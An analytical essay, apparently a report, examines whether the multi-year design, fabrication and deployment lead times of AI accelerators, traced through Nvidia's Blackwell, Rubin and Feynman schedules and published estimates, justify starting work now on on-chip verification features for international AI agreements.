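# Chip design and fabrication lead times as grounds for urgent on-chip verification features

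## The claim and the steps from chip specification to trained model

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU or a Google TPU, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. An on-chip verification feature, built into the chip's circuits or the low-level software that controls them, gives another party evidence of where the chip is or what it computes. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have proposed these features as a way for rival states to check on each other. Many of them argue that work on the features has to start well before any government needs them, because an accelerator takes years to design, manufacture and install.

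CNAS, a Washington think tank, made an early version of the argument in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It advised policymakers to begin at once, because the mechanisms would most likely take years to build and the need for them could also become acute within years. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argued for a more ambitious device called a flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure around the accelerator with a small auxiliary processor inside that checks what the accelerator does. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, because developers were planning massive data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might keep using the same hardware after that. That date is now close, but in April Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,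 still classed the device as needing research and development. Ansari also sees a second deadline, because governments can impose features on chips only while a few firms make all the advanced ones, and that concentration may not last.

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. States cannot verify an AI agreement without features on the chips themselves.
2. Those features need new silicon, meaning circuits that existing chips lack.
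3. New silicon takes years to get from a specification to a working data center.
4. The chips that will train frontier models in the late 2020s are taking their final form now.
5. So chip designers need the specification now.

The case for the first premise starts from a contrast with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that in a data center they would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one. They would need some instrument, but it could sit outside the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification, only one of which uses features built into the chips. Two use attached devices, such as taps on network cables and power sensors, and the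 other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven and on-chip verification in four. They also note that, as a last resort, a facility's operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. On that view, the main use of on-chip evidence is to let permitted work continue. The premise is too strong as it stands, but Baker and colleagues' weaker claim that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error is still defensible.

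Whether a feature needs new silicon depends on the feature. CNAS found much of the required functionality already present on commercial chips, while Ansari rates the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as a secure count of a chip's operations, as the least mature. Technical assessments of existing chips and design studies of the circuits they lack both bear on the premise that new silicon is needed.

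The third premise involves two delays, which *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) treats separately: the years it takes to design and manufacture hardware, and the longer time it takes for new accelerators to displace old ones. Published estimates, production records and the histories of earlier security features give evidence of how long each delay lasts.

The evidence for the fourth premise is product schedules, compared with a calculation of the latest useful date. Nvidia's next generation after Rubin is called Feynman. In July, *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) carried an unconfirmed report that Intel was close to a deal to help manufacture it. By the time a company is choosing factories for a chip, it has normally settled most of the chip's architecture. The US Chip Security Act is a practical test of the conclusion, because it sets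 deadlines for a demand that researchers mostly leave undated.

### What one state could check about another

The simplest check confirms a chip's identity. Many chips contain a root of trust, a small protected block that holds secret keys and lets only approved firmware run. (Firmware is the low-level software on a chip's own control processors, and the maker can usually update it after sale.) The chip can use one of those keys to sign a statement of which chip it is and what firmware or software it is running, and a remote verifier can then check the signature. Engineers call this remote attestation, and it is in commercial use. Google, for example, relies on on-chip mechanisms to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, according to CNAS.

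Checks on workload are more demanding. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a signed count of the computation a chip has done, a judgment of whether that computation was AI training, and detailed claims, such as that a developer ran a certain safety test or left certain data out of training. A verifier would also want to know which chips were working together, since a developer could otherwise report only some of them. States will not let a rival inspect their models, so many proposals build on confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide code and data even from the machine's owner and can attest to what is running. Petrie and colleagues want chips to support claims such as "this model took less than a given amount of computation to train" without disclosing the actual amount. They concede that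 there are some things no chip can verify. A chip used to search software for security holes, for example, cannot detect whether its user plans to fix or exploit them.

Suppose one state has promised to keep a batch of accelerators in a declared data center and another wants proof. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a response with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the response took. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A response after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. Responses to several landmarks narrow the area. The true distance is shorter than the limit because internet traffic takes detours and moves more slowly than light in a vacuum.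 An owner who delays the response only makes the chip look farther away.

The weak point of the location check is the key, because an owner who can copy it to a second chip can keep that chip in the declared building and have it respond for an accelerator that has left the country. The check therefore needs hardware that stores keys where the owner cannot read them. Nvidia's H100 has such a store, with keys that the manufacturer fuses into the GPU, so Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term. The H100 is less ready to count operations securely. Nvidia built its counters for debugging, and Ansari regards them as the weakest option against an adversary because firmware interfaces give access to them.

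### From architecture to training

What the third premise means in practice becomes clearer if one follows a tamper-resistant operation counter through the making of a chip.

The first stage is architecture, when a team decides how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how it will connect to memory and to other chips, and which security blocks to include. Almost everything is still open, so this is the natural time to give the team a specification that states what the counter must do, precisely enough for engineers to build and test it. "Count operations in a way the owner cannot falsify" would be too vague, because designers would have to know which operations count, how often the chip reports and which attacks the counter must withstand. They are already guessing about much else. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) describes the architect's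 problem as predicting where a fast-moving research field will be years later, when the chip is in service.

In detailed design, engineers describe the circuits in a hardware description language, and software tools turn that code into a layout of transistors and wires. The team can still add a block, but it gets harder as the layout fills, because each new block takes space and power from the others and can disrupt the timing of nearby signals. Space is a minor problem for security features. The off-switch blocks proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* need fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 of them would use about 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Wiring is probably a bigger problem, since a counter needs a connection to every arithmetic unit whose work it counts.

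Pre-silicon testing runs alongside the design work. Engineers simulate the circuits in software, run them on reprogrammable chips and prove some of their properties mathematically. They call this testing "verification", which is easy to confuse with treaty verification when reading the literature. When the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) calls hardware design verification perhaps the most significant challenge in chip design, it means the search for logic errors before manufacture. A treaty feature would also need a good deal of this testing. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that security flaws introduced before fabrication can stay hidden into deployment. In a treaty feature, a rival state would be looking for such flaws. Fixing a mistake at this stage means rewriting some code and running another round of tests. Teams become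 less willing to add features as the end of the design work approaches, because each one reopens finished work.

At tape-out, the company hands the finished design to the factory. Mask makers turn the design into masks, the stencils used to print each layer of circuitry on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. After that, adding a circuit requires a respin, which is a corrected version that needs new masks and another pass through the factory. The cheaper kind of respin changes only the wiring layers and can connect spare gates. That might repair a faulty counter, but it is unlikely to create one if the designers hadn't planned for it.

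Wafer fabrication then takes months and leaves no room for design changes. In packaging, the factory tests the dies, cuts them apart and mounts them beside stacks of fast memory. The company can still change the number of dies and the amount of memory in each package at this stage. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, June 2026) describes such a change to a product that Nvidia had already announced. If the report is right, Nvidia made a large change late, though possibly without altering the circuits on each die. A company could also add a security processor during packaging, on a small extra die, provided the main die already has a connection for it. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, proposes monitoring memory production, die fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could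 keep track of chips at these steps whether or not the chips have any special features.

The first packaged chips go to a laboratory for bring-up. Engineers switch on one block after another, measure speed and power, and finish the firmware. When they find a fault, they work around it in firmware if possible and otherwise order a respin. At this stage they could still fix a counter that is present in the circuits but gives wrong readings.

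During the ramp, production rises from the first working chips to full volume. A revised die can enter production partway through, so that later units have a feature that earlier ones lack. Meanwhile, server makers fit the chips onto circuit boards and the boards into racks, and data-center operators supply power, cooling and network links. These steps can also be delayed. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, attributed the reported delay to problems with a circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia's chief executive said soon afterwards that the company's roadmap was intact but did not address the rumored delay, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

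Training begins on whatever hardware is in place. Operators can still update firmware and attach devices, but the dies stay the same until someone replaces them. New chips also join a stock of installed accelerators, most of which may predate the feature. The relevant lead time for an agreement therefore runs from the specification of a feature to its presence in enough installed chips to make a difference, and that number depends on the agreement. A pilot between two laboratories might need a few hundred chips, whereas a cap on all large training runs would have to account for nearly every accelerator that could be used in one.

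### Four places for a feature

This sequence binds only features that live on the die. Petrie and Aarne compare several alternatives, and their trade-offs, with board-level changes set apart from changes to the die, look roughly like this:

| Place | Last practical point of entry | Chips already in use | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Detailed design, before tape-out | Out of reach | Best access to the chip's internal signals; hardest to tamper with | Slowest; needs the chip designer's help |
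| Board | Completion of the board or server design | Mostly out of reach, unless the part is replaceable | Leaves the die alone | Sees less of the computation; exposed wiring |
| Firmware | Any time | Within reach | Fastest; runs on the chip itself | Limited to existing circuits and their protections |
| Separate device | Any time after someone has built it | Within reach | Outside parties can design and audit it | Easier to disconnect or deceive |

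The boundaries in the table are approximate. A network card is part of the server, but an operator can often swap it for another make, as Amazon does in some Nvidia systems. Petrie and Aarne think a modified card could be a good place for a flexHEG's checking processor because traffic between servers passes through it. Some network taps would work on existing machines, but the strongest versions, according to Baker and colleagues, need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Chips generally accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so firmware changes also depend on the manufacturer's cooperation. An attacker with physical access may be able to defeat that signature check with a well-timed disturbance to the chip's voltage. Ordinary software on the server's main processors is another option, and it relies on the same hardware protections.

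A feature on the die that misses tape-out has to wait for a respin or the next generation of the chip. A firmware feature has no such deadline, though developers still need to write it and attackers need to test it. Separate devices fall in between. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists both added processors and new chips among the mechanisms that need substantial work in advance, but predicts that the added processors will take less time. O'Gara and colleagues argue that long lead times make major changes to accelerator designs look less promising, and make methods that can be retrofitted to existing chips especially valuable. Manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without verification features, and each year of delay adds to the stock that is hard to govern.

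## Published estimates of how long verification features would take

Only a few authors have estimated the lead time, and their estimates range from one month to eight years. Much of that variation comes from using different endpoints. Some estimates end when the technology works or when the first chips ship, while others continue until older chips no longer matter.

### Estimates for new silicon

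CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years of technical work to harden the security features on AI chips so that an owner cannot tamper with them unnoticed. CNAS considered this the main technical problem. The estimate excludes the time needed to replace chips already in use. Ansari adds four years for that, based on the same CNAS research, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

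The numbers were already more than two years old when Ansari wrote in April 2026. Ansari also applies them to an on-chip operation counter, one of the least mature features, whereas CNAS had in mind a security module that mostly extends functions chips already have. The total may therefore be too low for a counter. Ansari argues that the wait is about as long as a few firms will remain the only makers of advanced chips. That comparison is loose, because the assessments Ansari cites disagree widely about China's progress. In one, Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, and in another, self-sufficiency is years or even decades away.

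Petrie and Aarne split the delay into two parts. They roughly guess that working a change into all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years from the day the manufacturer actively starts. For the second part, they use an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that a generation of chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. The second estimate assumes that Nvidia's installed computing power keeps growing about 2.3-fold a year, because old chips lose importance only as new ones outnumber them. If growth slows, the delay gets longer.

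Counted from April 2025, when the report was published, this range gives an end date between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The report's goal of having flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 therefore applied to the start of the transition. Even if manufacturers had met it, developers could have kept using older chips without the device until at least the end of 2028.

The shortest estimate for replacing the stock of chips comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finished in November 2024. In an appendix on mechanisms that need an early start, they estimate that it would take 2 to 5 years to fabricate new chips with stronger security and for those chips to saturate the stock. Elsewhere they allow at least two years, and probably more, just to develop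 and test a chip that can run AI models but not train them, before mass production. That chip would depart further from current designs than a more secure accelerator would, but the comparison still makes two years look very short for designing a secure chip, manufacturing it and replacing most of the installed stock.

Scher and Thiergart's estimates assume that political will would be on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that governments could then mobilize thousands of people. They call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly. Their ranges are best read as what might be possible in an emergency. A government that started now, without a crisis, should expect to take longer.

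An informal estimate from 2026 uses a much earlier endpoint, the first shipment. Its author, relying on personal experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, estimates that a change to the die would take more than two years. On that basis, a die-level feature could first appear in 2028, in Nvidia's Feynman generation, and only if Nvidia could take on the change immediately. The author also reports that about a year passed between the release of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the first models trained on them. A similar gap would push the first training runs on verifiable Feynman chips to about 2029.

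### Estimates for firmware and added devices

Under the same informal estimate, changes outside the die would take far less time. Adding a microcontroller (a very small processor) to the circuit board would take a few months. Firmware could take a few weeks, or more realistically one to two months. Some board changes would be slower. For instance, a new memory configuration depends on memory that is in short supply.

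The microcontroller could compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each set of model weights on its way to the accelerator, and keep a list of the results. Training changes the weights constantly, so a very long list of different hashes would suggest that the chip was training a model, while a list of only a few thousand would suggest that it was running finished models. The test is imperfect, and a state that wanted to cheat would look for ways around the microcontroller, but it would give inspectors some evidence within months.

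Petrie and Aarne give a very different estimate for seemingly similar work. They expect deploying a flexHEG through firmware or retrofitted parts to take 2 to 4 years, if it proves easy to integrate with current hardware. Even the low end of that range is longer than their best-case estimate of one year for changing the leading chip designs, because the two estimates have different starting points. The estimate for new designs starts when a manufacturer begins work, while the estimate for retrofits starts with an outside research project that still has to invent much of the system.

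The project they describe has to produce the enclosure, the checking processor, a way of recording what a group of accelerators computed, and software that checks the record against a rule. Their estimates for the separate tasks add up to between about 50 and more than 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts into a working system. A team of 30 would need roughly 1.7 to 3.1 years if the work divided perfectly, but it would not, because the later parts depend on the earlier ones. Two to four years is therefore a plausible figure for the whole project. Writing and releasing firmware could plausibly take one to two months once someone has decided what it should do.

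Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1 to 3 years. They also estimate under two years for designing and testing one version before installation, and 2 to 5 years for the main flexHEG design. Quoting only one of these estimates can make the report sound optimistic or pessimistic.

Estimates for location checks differ because they assume different opponents. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) lists country-level location verification among the mechanisms that firms could implement immediately. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarizes, thought a software-only version would be feasible soon, using several dozen landmark servers and costing less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart give 2 to 4 years, even though they think the check may not require new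 hardware. CNAS was mainly concerned with smugglers, while Scher and Thiergart considered a state that might physically extract a chip's private key, an attack they doubted current chips could withstand.

### The estimates side by side

| Source | What it covers | Clock starts | Clock stops | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Hardened security on AI chips | Leading firms begin work | Technology works | 18 months to 4 years | Authors' judgment |
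| Ansari | On-chip operation counter | Leading firms begin work | Deployment is wide enough | 5.5 to 8 years | Figures from CNAS's research |
| Petrie and Aarne | Feature built into the die or board | Manufacturer begins work | Older chips lose their use at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Rough guess plus Epoch AI's data |
| Petrie and Aarne | Firmware or retrofitted device | Research project begins | Deployment | 2 to 4 years | Judgment; assumes easy integration |
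| Scher and Thiergart | New chips with stronger security | Design begins | New chips saturate the stock | 2 to 5 years | Quick judgment; assumes a crisis |
| Scher and Thiergart | Processor and enclosure added to existing chips | Design begins | Installation | 1 to 3 years | Quick judgment; assumes a crisis |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Major change to an accelerator design | Design begins | Production | "Several years" | Expert workshop |
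| Informal estimate, 2026 | Change to the die | Manufacturer accepts the change | First chips ship | More than 2 years | Experience and industry conversations |
| Informal estimate, 2026 | Microcontroller on the board | Manufacturer accepts the change | First boards ship | A few months | Experience and industry conversations |
| Informal estimate, 2026 | Firmware | Manufacturer accepts the change | Update ships | 1 to 2 months | Experience and industry conversations |

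The estimates for the first chips with a new feature are close. Petrie and Aarne's range of 1 to 4 years is consistent with both the informal estimate of more than two years and "several years." When the estimates include the time to replace older chips, nearly all of Ansari's range falls within Petrie and Aarne's, which starts almost two years lower.

Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 2 to 5 years is the exception. If old chips stay useful for 2.7 to 3.9 years after their successors launch, a five-year total leaves 1.1 to 2.3 years to design and manufacture the new ones, and a two-year total is too short even for the old chips to become obsolete. The assumption of a crisis may explain some of the gap, because governments could order developers to retire old accelerators instead of waiting for the market to make them obsolete. Without such an order, Petrie and Aarne's range is the better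 guide.

### What the numbers rest on

None of these estimates includes a manufacturer's schedule. Petrie and Aarne say in a footnote that Nvidia does not publicize its design timelines, and that some sources say a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. Published data support only Epoch AI's figure for how long old chips stay useful, which concerns replacement. The estimates of how long a feature takes to design and manufacture rest only on expert judgment.

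The people who wrote these estimates also largely know each other. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the January CNAS report (CNAS 2024), and Aarne later wrote the flexHEG estimate with James Petrie. Petrie also co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart thank both Petrie and Withers for feedback or discussion. This is normal in a small field and doesn't make the estimates wrong, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the writers didn't know each other.

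The ranges probably leave out early work, because they start when someone who knows what to build begins building it. Nobody has reached that point for the more ambitious features. In their summary, Baker and colleagues list the open problems without estimating how many years they would take to solve. For on-chip verification, these include a protocol for checking what code a chip has run, a method for comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design, and thoroughly vetted designs for the security hardware. They then list getting the designs into leading chips, the step that most published lead times describe. The ranges also apply only if the manufacturer cooperates, and a reluctant firm could add any amount of time.

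AI may shorten the engineering work. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a small accelerator, specialized for one compression algorithm, in 80 hours. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 predate this result, so their figures for design work may already be too high. However, faster design does not speed up wafer fabrication or the deployment of new chips in data centers.

### Two conclusions from the same delay

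Most of these authors conclude that work should begin at once. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research cannot wait until a policy requires it, because lead times are so long. They want researchers to prepare a set of tools that governments can later use or ignore. CNAS adds that a feature can remain unused on a chip until a government wants it, so building it in early does not commit anyone to a treaty.

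Starting early is risky because nobody knows what a treaty will require, and mistakes in silicon are slow to correct. Ansari points out that if cryptographers find a weakness in an algorithm built into a chip's circuits, the owner has to replace the hardware. CNAS also warned in its December 2024 working paper that rushing mechanisms out without research and testing could force a choice between security and usability. Petrie and Aarne propose putting the rules in updatable software on the checking processor. Designers would then have to settle the processor's connections, its keys and who may approve an update, but could leave the rules until later. This is a reasonable solution for a flexHEG, but it helps less with a fixed counter, whose designers must decide in advance what to count.

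Others respond to the same delay by not relying on new silicon at all. One, who made the informal estimate, doubts that die-level verification can be ready in time if very capable AI arrives before 2030, and so prefers changes to boards and firmware. Cankaya, in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a system that rival states could retrofit to existing hardware. The version on the forum LessWrong is titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. Cankaya leaves aside the problem of data centers that the verifier doesn't know about, which on-chip features alone would not solve either. Low-tech measures could come sooner still. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could set up a registry of chips and their locations in under a year, and that access for inspectors can often substitute for missing technology.

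The right conclusion depends on when states will need the evidence. An agreement that had to work in 2028 would depend on inspectors, firmware and whatever devices engineers had finished by then, because even on optimistic estimates the first chips with new silicon would only just be arriving. For an agreement in the mid-2030s, features specified now could be on most of the chips that matter. States that gave up on new silicon would still have reason to hurry, since a retrofit that takes one to three years has to begin before the crisis that makes them want it. Retrofits might also fail. If a flexHEG proves hard to integrate with existing machines, Petrie and Aarne expect that it will have to wait for accelerator designers to build it in. A state that had planned only for retrofits would then face the full delay for new silicon, starting years late.

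## Production records: how long AI accelerators take to design and ship

Nvidia does not publish a chip development schedule, and all these estimates lack one. But the dates of its executives' statements at trade shows and on earnings calls establish when most of the steps from tape-out onward happened. The work before tape-out is harder to time because it starts long before Nvidia mentions a chip in public.

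### Three generations of Nvidia chips

Rubin, the generation that Nvidia began shipping this fall, has the fullest record. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, announced it in Taipei on June 2, 2024, as a platform already in development for 2026 (Hetzner, 2024, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang plays down competition worries as key supplier disappoints*). On August 22, 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had taped out six new Rubin chips, which included the GPU, a central processor and several networking chips, and that they were in the factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips (Taipei Times, 2025). All six were back from the manufacturers by January 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026). At the end of May, Nvidia (2026) announced that Rubin was ramping into full production and would ship from the fall. Deliveries began in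 the quarter that ended on October 25 (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), and by mid-November five cloud companies had racks running.

The first deliveries therefore came 13 to 14 months after tape-out. That interval alone is longer than the one-year low end of Petrie and Aarne's range. A year may be enough to change the board, but it looks too short to change the die.

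About four and a half of the 14 months from tape-out to first deliveries passed between Huang's August and January statements, roughly the time a factory needs to make and package one batch. The rest went into testing the first chips, correcting the design and making the chips for sale. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's account of the plan, which was to start trial production in October 2025, finalize the design by March 2026 and begin mass production in the second quarter. If Nvidia kept to that plan, it could still change the design for about seven months after tape-out and finalized it about seven months before the first deliveries.

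Those open months are meant for repairs. A company could in principle also use them to add a security block, but it would then be mass-producing a circuit that nobody had tested in silicon. Tape-out is therefore the practical deadline for a feature that has to withstand attacks by a rival state. The later date matters mainly for fixing a feature that the first chips already have.

Blackwell, the previous generation, is less fully documented. Nvidia gave no tape-out date, but Huang held up a finished chip at the launch in March 2024, so the design probably went to the factory in 2023. Customers received samples between May and July 2024. Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter ending in January 2025, and its results for the next quarter described the 72-GPU racks as in full-scale production. In July 2025 OpenAI said it had begun early training runs in Abilene, Texas, at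 its data center, using Blackwell racks that Oracle had started to deliver a month earlier. This was about 16 months after the launch and perhaps 20 months after tape-out.

Large cloud companies completed the last stage, putting Rubin into production, in about a month, half the time they had needed for Blackwell, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. One likely reason is that Rubin's racks are the third generation of a design that server makers already knew how to build.

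Nvidia's next architecture after Rubin and its enlarged version, Rubin Ultra, is Feynman. Huang put Feynman on the public roadmap in March 2025, and in November 2026 Nvidia still planned Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. According to *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Feynman is expected in the second half of 2028. If it takes as long as Rubin did from tape-out to delivery, it will tape out between May and November 2027. It could well take longer, because, according to the same report, Feynman is to combine a new TSMC process called A16 with stacked dies, custom memory and optical links inside the package.

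| Generation | Announcement | Tape-out | First working chips | Production shipments | Use in data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | March 2024 | Probably 2023 | By March 2024; customer samples May to July 2024 | From the quarter ending January 2025 | Early training runs at OpenAI by July 2025 |
| Rubin | June 2024 | By August 22, 2025 | By January 5, 2026 | From the quarter ending October 25, 2026 | Racks running at five cloud companies, November 2026 |
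| Feynman | March 2025 | Estimate: May to November 2027 | Estimate: fall 2027 to spring 2028 | Planned for 2028, probably the second half | Estimate: 2029 |

The estimates for Feynman assume that nothing goes wrong outside the chip, but the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Kyber, the 144-chip rack for Rubin Ultra, has been delayed by more than 12 months. Huang had shown the rack on stage only three months before news of the delay (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). Nvidia can still sell Rubin Ultra in its older rack, but James notes that the company has no proven way to scale it beyond that. Such a delay holds back every feature on the chip, however early the designers received the specification.

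### What the Blackwell correction cost

In 2024 Nvidia had to change Blackwell after the first chips had come back from the factory, which gives a rare measure of how much delay a late change causes. In May the company expected production shipments in its fiscal second quarter (May to July), a ramp in the third and working customer data centers in the fourth, CIO Dive reported. Nvidia then found that too few of the chips on each wafer were usable, and by late August it had changed the mask. Customers had received only samples in the second quarter, and the company now scheduled the ramp for the fourth, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* (2024). The ramp had slipped by one quarter and production shipments by up to two, so the correction caused a delay of roughly three to six months.

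The Blackwell fix was about as small as a change to silicon can be. Huang said no functional changes were necessary. In October 2024 he added that the flawed chips had worked and that the only harm was a low yield, according to *Nvidia’s design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024). Nvidia could therefore keep shipping working samples while the factory switched to the new mask, and server makers could keep testing their machines. Nvidia also had the full attention of TSMC, which Huang credited with helping it recover at an incredible pace, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*.

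Adding a new function to the chip would have fewer of these advantages. Engineers would have to design and simulate the circuit before anyone could make a mask, and customers would have to retest the chip. If that took another three to six months, the total delay would be six to twelve months. With a delay close to twelve months, the company might as well put the feature in its next product.

Masks are a minor part of the cost of a respin. By industry estimates, a full set for a leading process costs tens of millions of dollars. A $40 million set would equal about 45 minutes of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Scrapped parts cost more. Nvidia wrote down $908 million in the quarter of the correction, which The Next Platform attributed primarily to failed Blackwell parts. Postponed sales would be larger still. Nvidia's data-center revenue is now $107.6 billion a quarter,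 so holding back a fifth of it for three months would postpone more than $20 billion. A government that asked for a late respin would be asking the company to accept a cost on that scale.

Some researchers want to place small auxiliary processors beside the accelerator. Manufacturers would sell far fewer of these than accelerators, so a leading-edge mask set would add more to the cost of each chip. The processors also do not need the fastest transistors, so an older process with cheaper masks would usually be enough.

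### Several generations at once

Nvidia releases a new accelerator every year, but the designs overlap, so a specification delivered this winter could not be in next winter's chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate in a footnote that a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. On that estimate, Rubin's designers would have started work in the fall of 2023, three years before its first deliveries and about half a year before Nvidia launched Blackwell. Feynman's designers would have started in the second half of 2025, around the time that Rubin taped out.

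That makes the fall of 2025 a crowded season. Nvidia was selling Blackwell and its successor Blackwell Ultra, waiting for the first Rubin chips, designing Rubin Ultra and working out Feynman's architecture. A university that graduates a class every June is in the same position, since nobody concludes from the yearly ceremony that a degree takes a year. Queueing theory has a formula for it, called Little's law:

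*L = λW*

Here *λ* is the number of products finished per year, *W* is the number of years each one takes, and *L* is the average number in progress. If a company finishes one product a year and each takes three years, it has three in progress at any time. A company can raise *λ* by hiring more teams without changing *W*.

Nvidia is already well into developing its next generation of chips by the time the public can buy the current one. The 凤凰网 report, from August 2026, describes the company rapidly moving research staff and suppliers to Feynman just as Rubin's ramp began, about two years before Feynman is due.

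Only every second Nvidia product is a new architecture. Blackwell, Rubin and Feynman are two years apart, and the Ultra versions between them build on the chips before them. An Ultra version might suit a small addition if it has a new die, but Nvidia could instead build one from the existing die with more memory. If the pattern continues, a feature that misses Feynman could not ship until a revised Feynman in about 2029 or a new architecture in about 2030.

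Coordination is harder because each generation includes several chips. According to SemiWiki, Huang has said that Rubin's six simultaneous chips broke with an earlier practice of one or two per generation. This seems inconsistent with his remark, quoted by HotHardware, that Blackwell needed seven types of chip designed from scratch, though perhaps the two counts use different definitions of a new chip. Either way, a feature that had to record which GPUs were working together might need circuits in the GPU, the switch and the network card, and all three design teams would need the specification in time for the same generation.

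### Wafers, packaging and memory

Fabrication is slow because a wafer goes through many steps in sequence. A leading process uses roughly 80 masks, and the deposition, exposure, etching and cleaning for each mask take a day to a day and a half on average, including time in queues, for a total of 80 to 120 days. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, published similar figures of about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. It put packaging and testing at up to six more weeks, which brings the maximum to 26 weeks.

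A factory can speed up a few wafers by moving them to the front of every queue. This helps with the first test batch but not with mass production, because moving some wafers ahead delays others. A larger order also doesn't come out sooner if the machines it needs are busy.

Packaging has often limited how many accelerators the industry can make. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet only about 80% of demand for CoWoS, the method it uses to mount AI dies beside their memory, and expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. With Nvidia's Feynman chip, the constraint shifts to a different method, in which TSMC stacks dies vertically. TSMC had planned a stacking capacity of 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. According to 凤凰网, it now plans 50,000 by the end of 2027, partly because of Feynman. Zafar (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Feynman AI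 Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* that an analyst expects another packaging method, built on glass and linked to Feynman, to enter production in 2028. Each of these methods could cause delays unrelated to verification.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips beside the dies, takes roughly half a year from wafer to finished stack, and buyers reserve it well before that. In May 2024 the Korean maker SK Hynix said it had sold all its production for 2024 and nearly all for 2025. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion this fall, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), and Kerravala reports that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. These contracts reserve capacity but do not lock in the circuit design. A security block that takes up half a percent of the die would hardly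 affect them, but a feature that needed extra memory in each package would compete for memory that is already sold.

### The ramp, and why new factories rarely matter

Once production starts, an existing factory can raise output very quickly. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, compared with Blackwell's $11 billion, and Nvidia calls Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history. But the $20 billion was only about 19% of data-center revenue for the quarter, and the rest came from older chips and other equipment. A feature introduced with Rubin would therefore have been missing from most of what Nvidia sold that fall.

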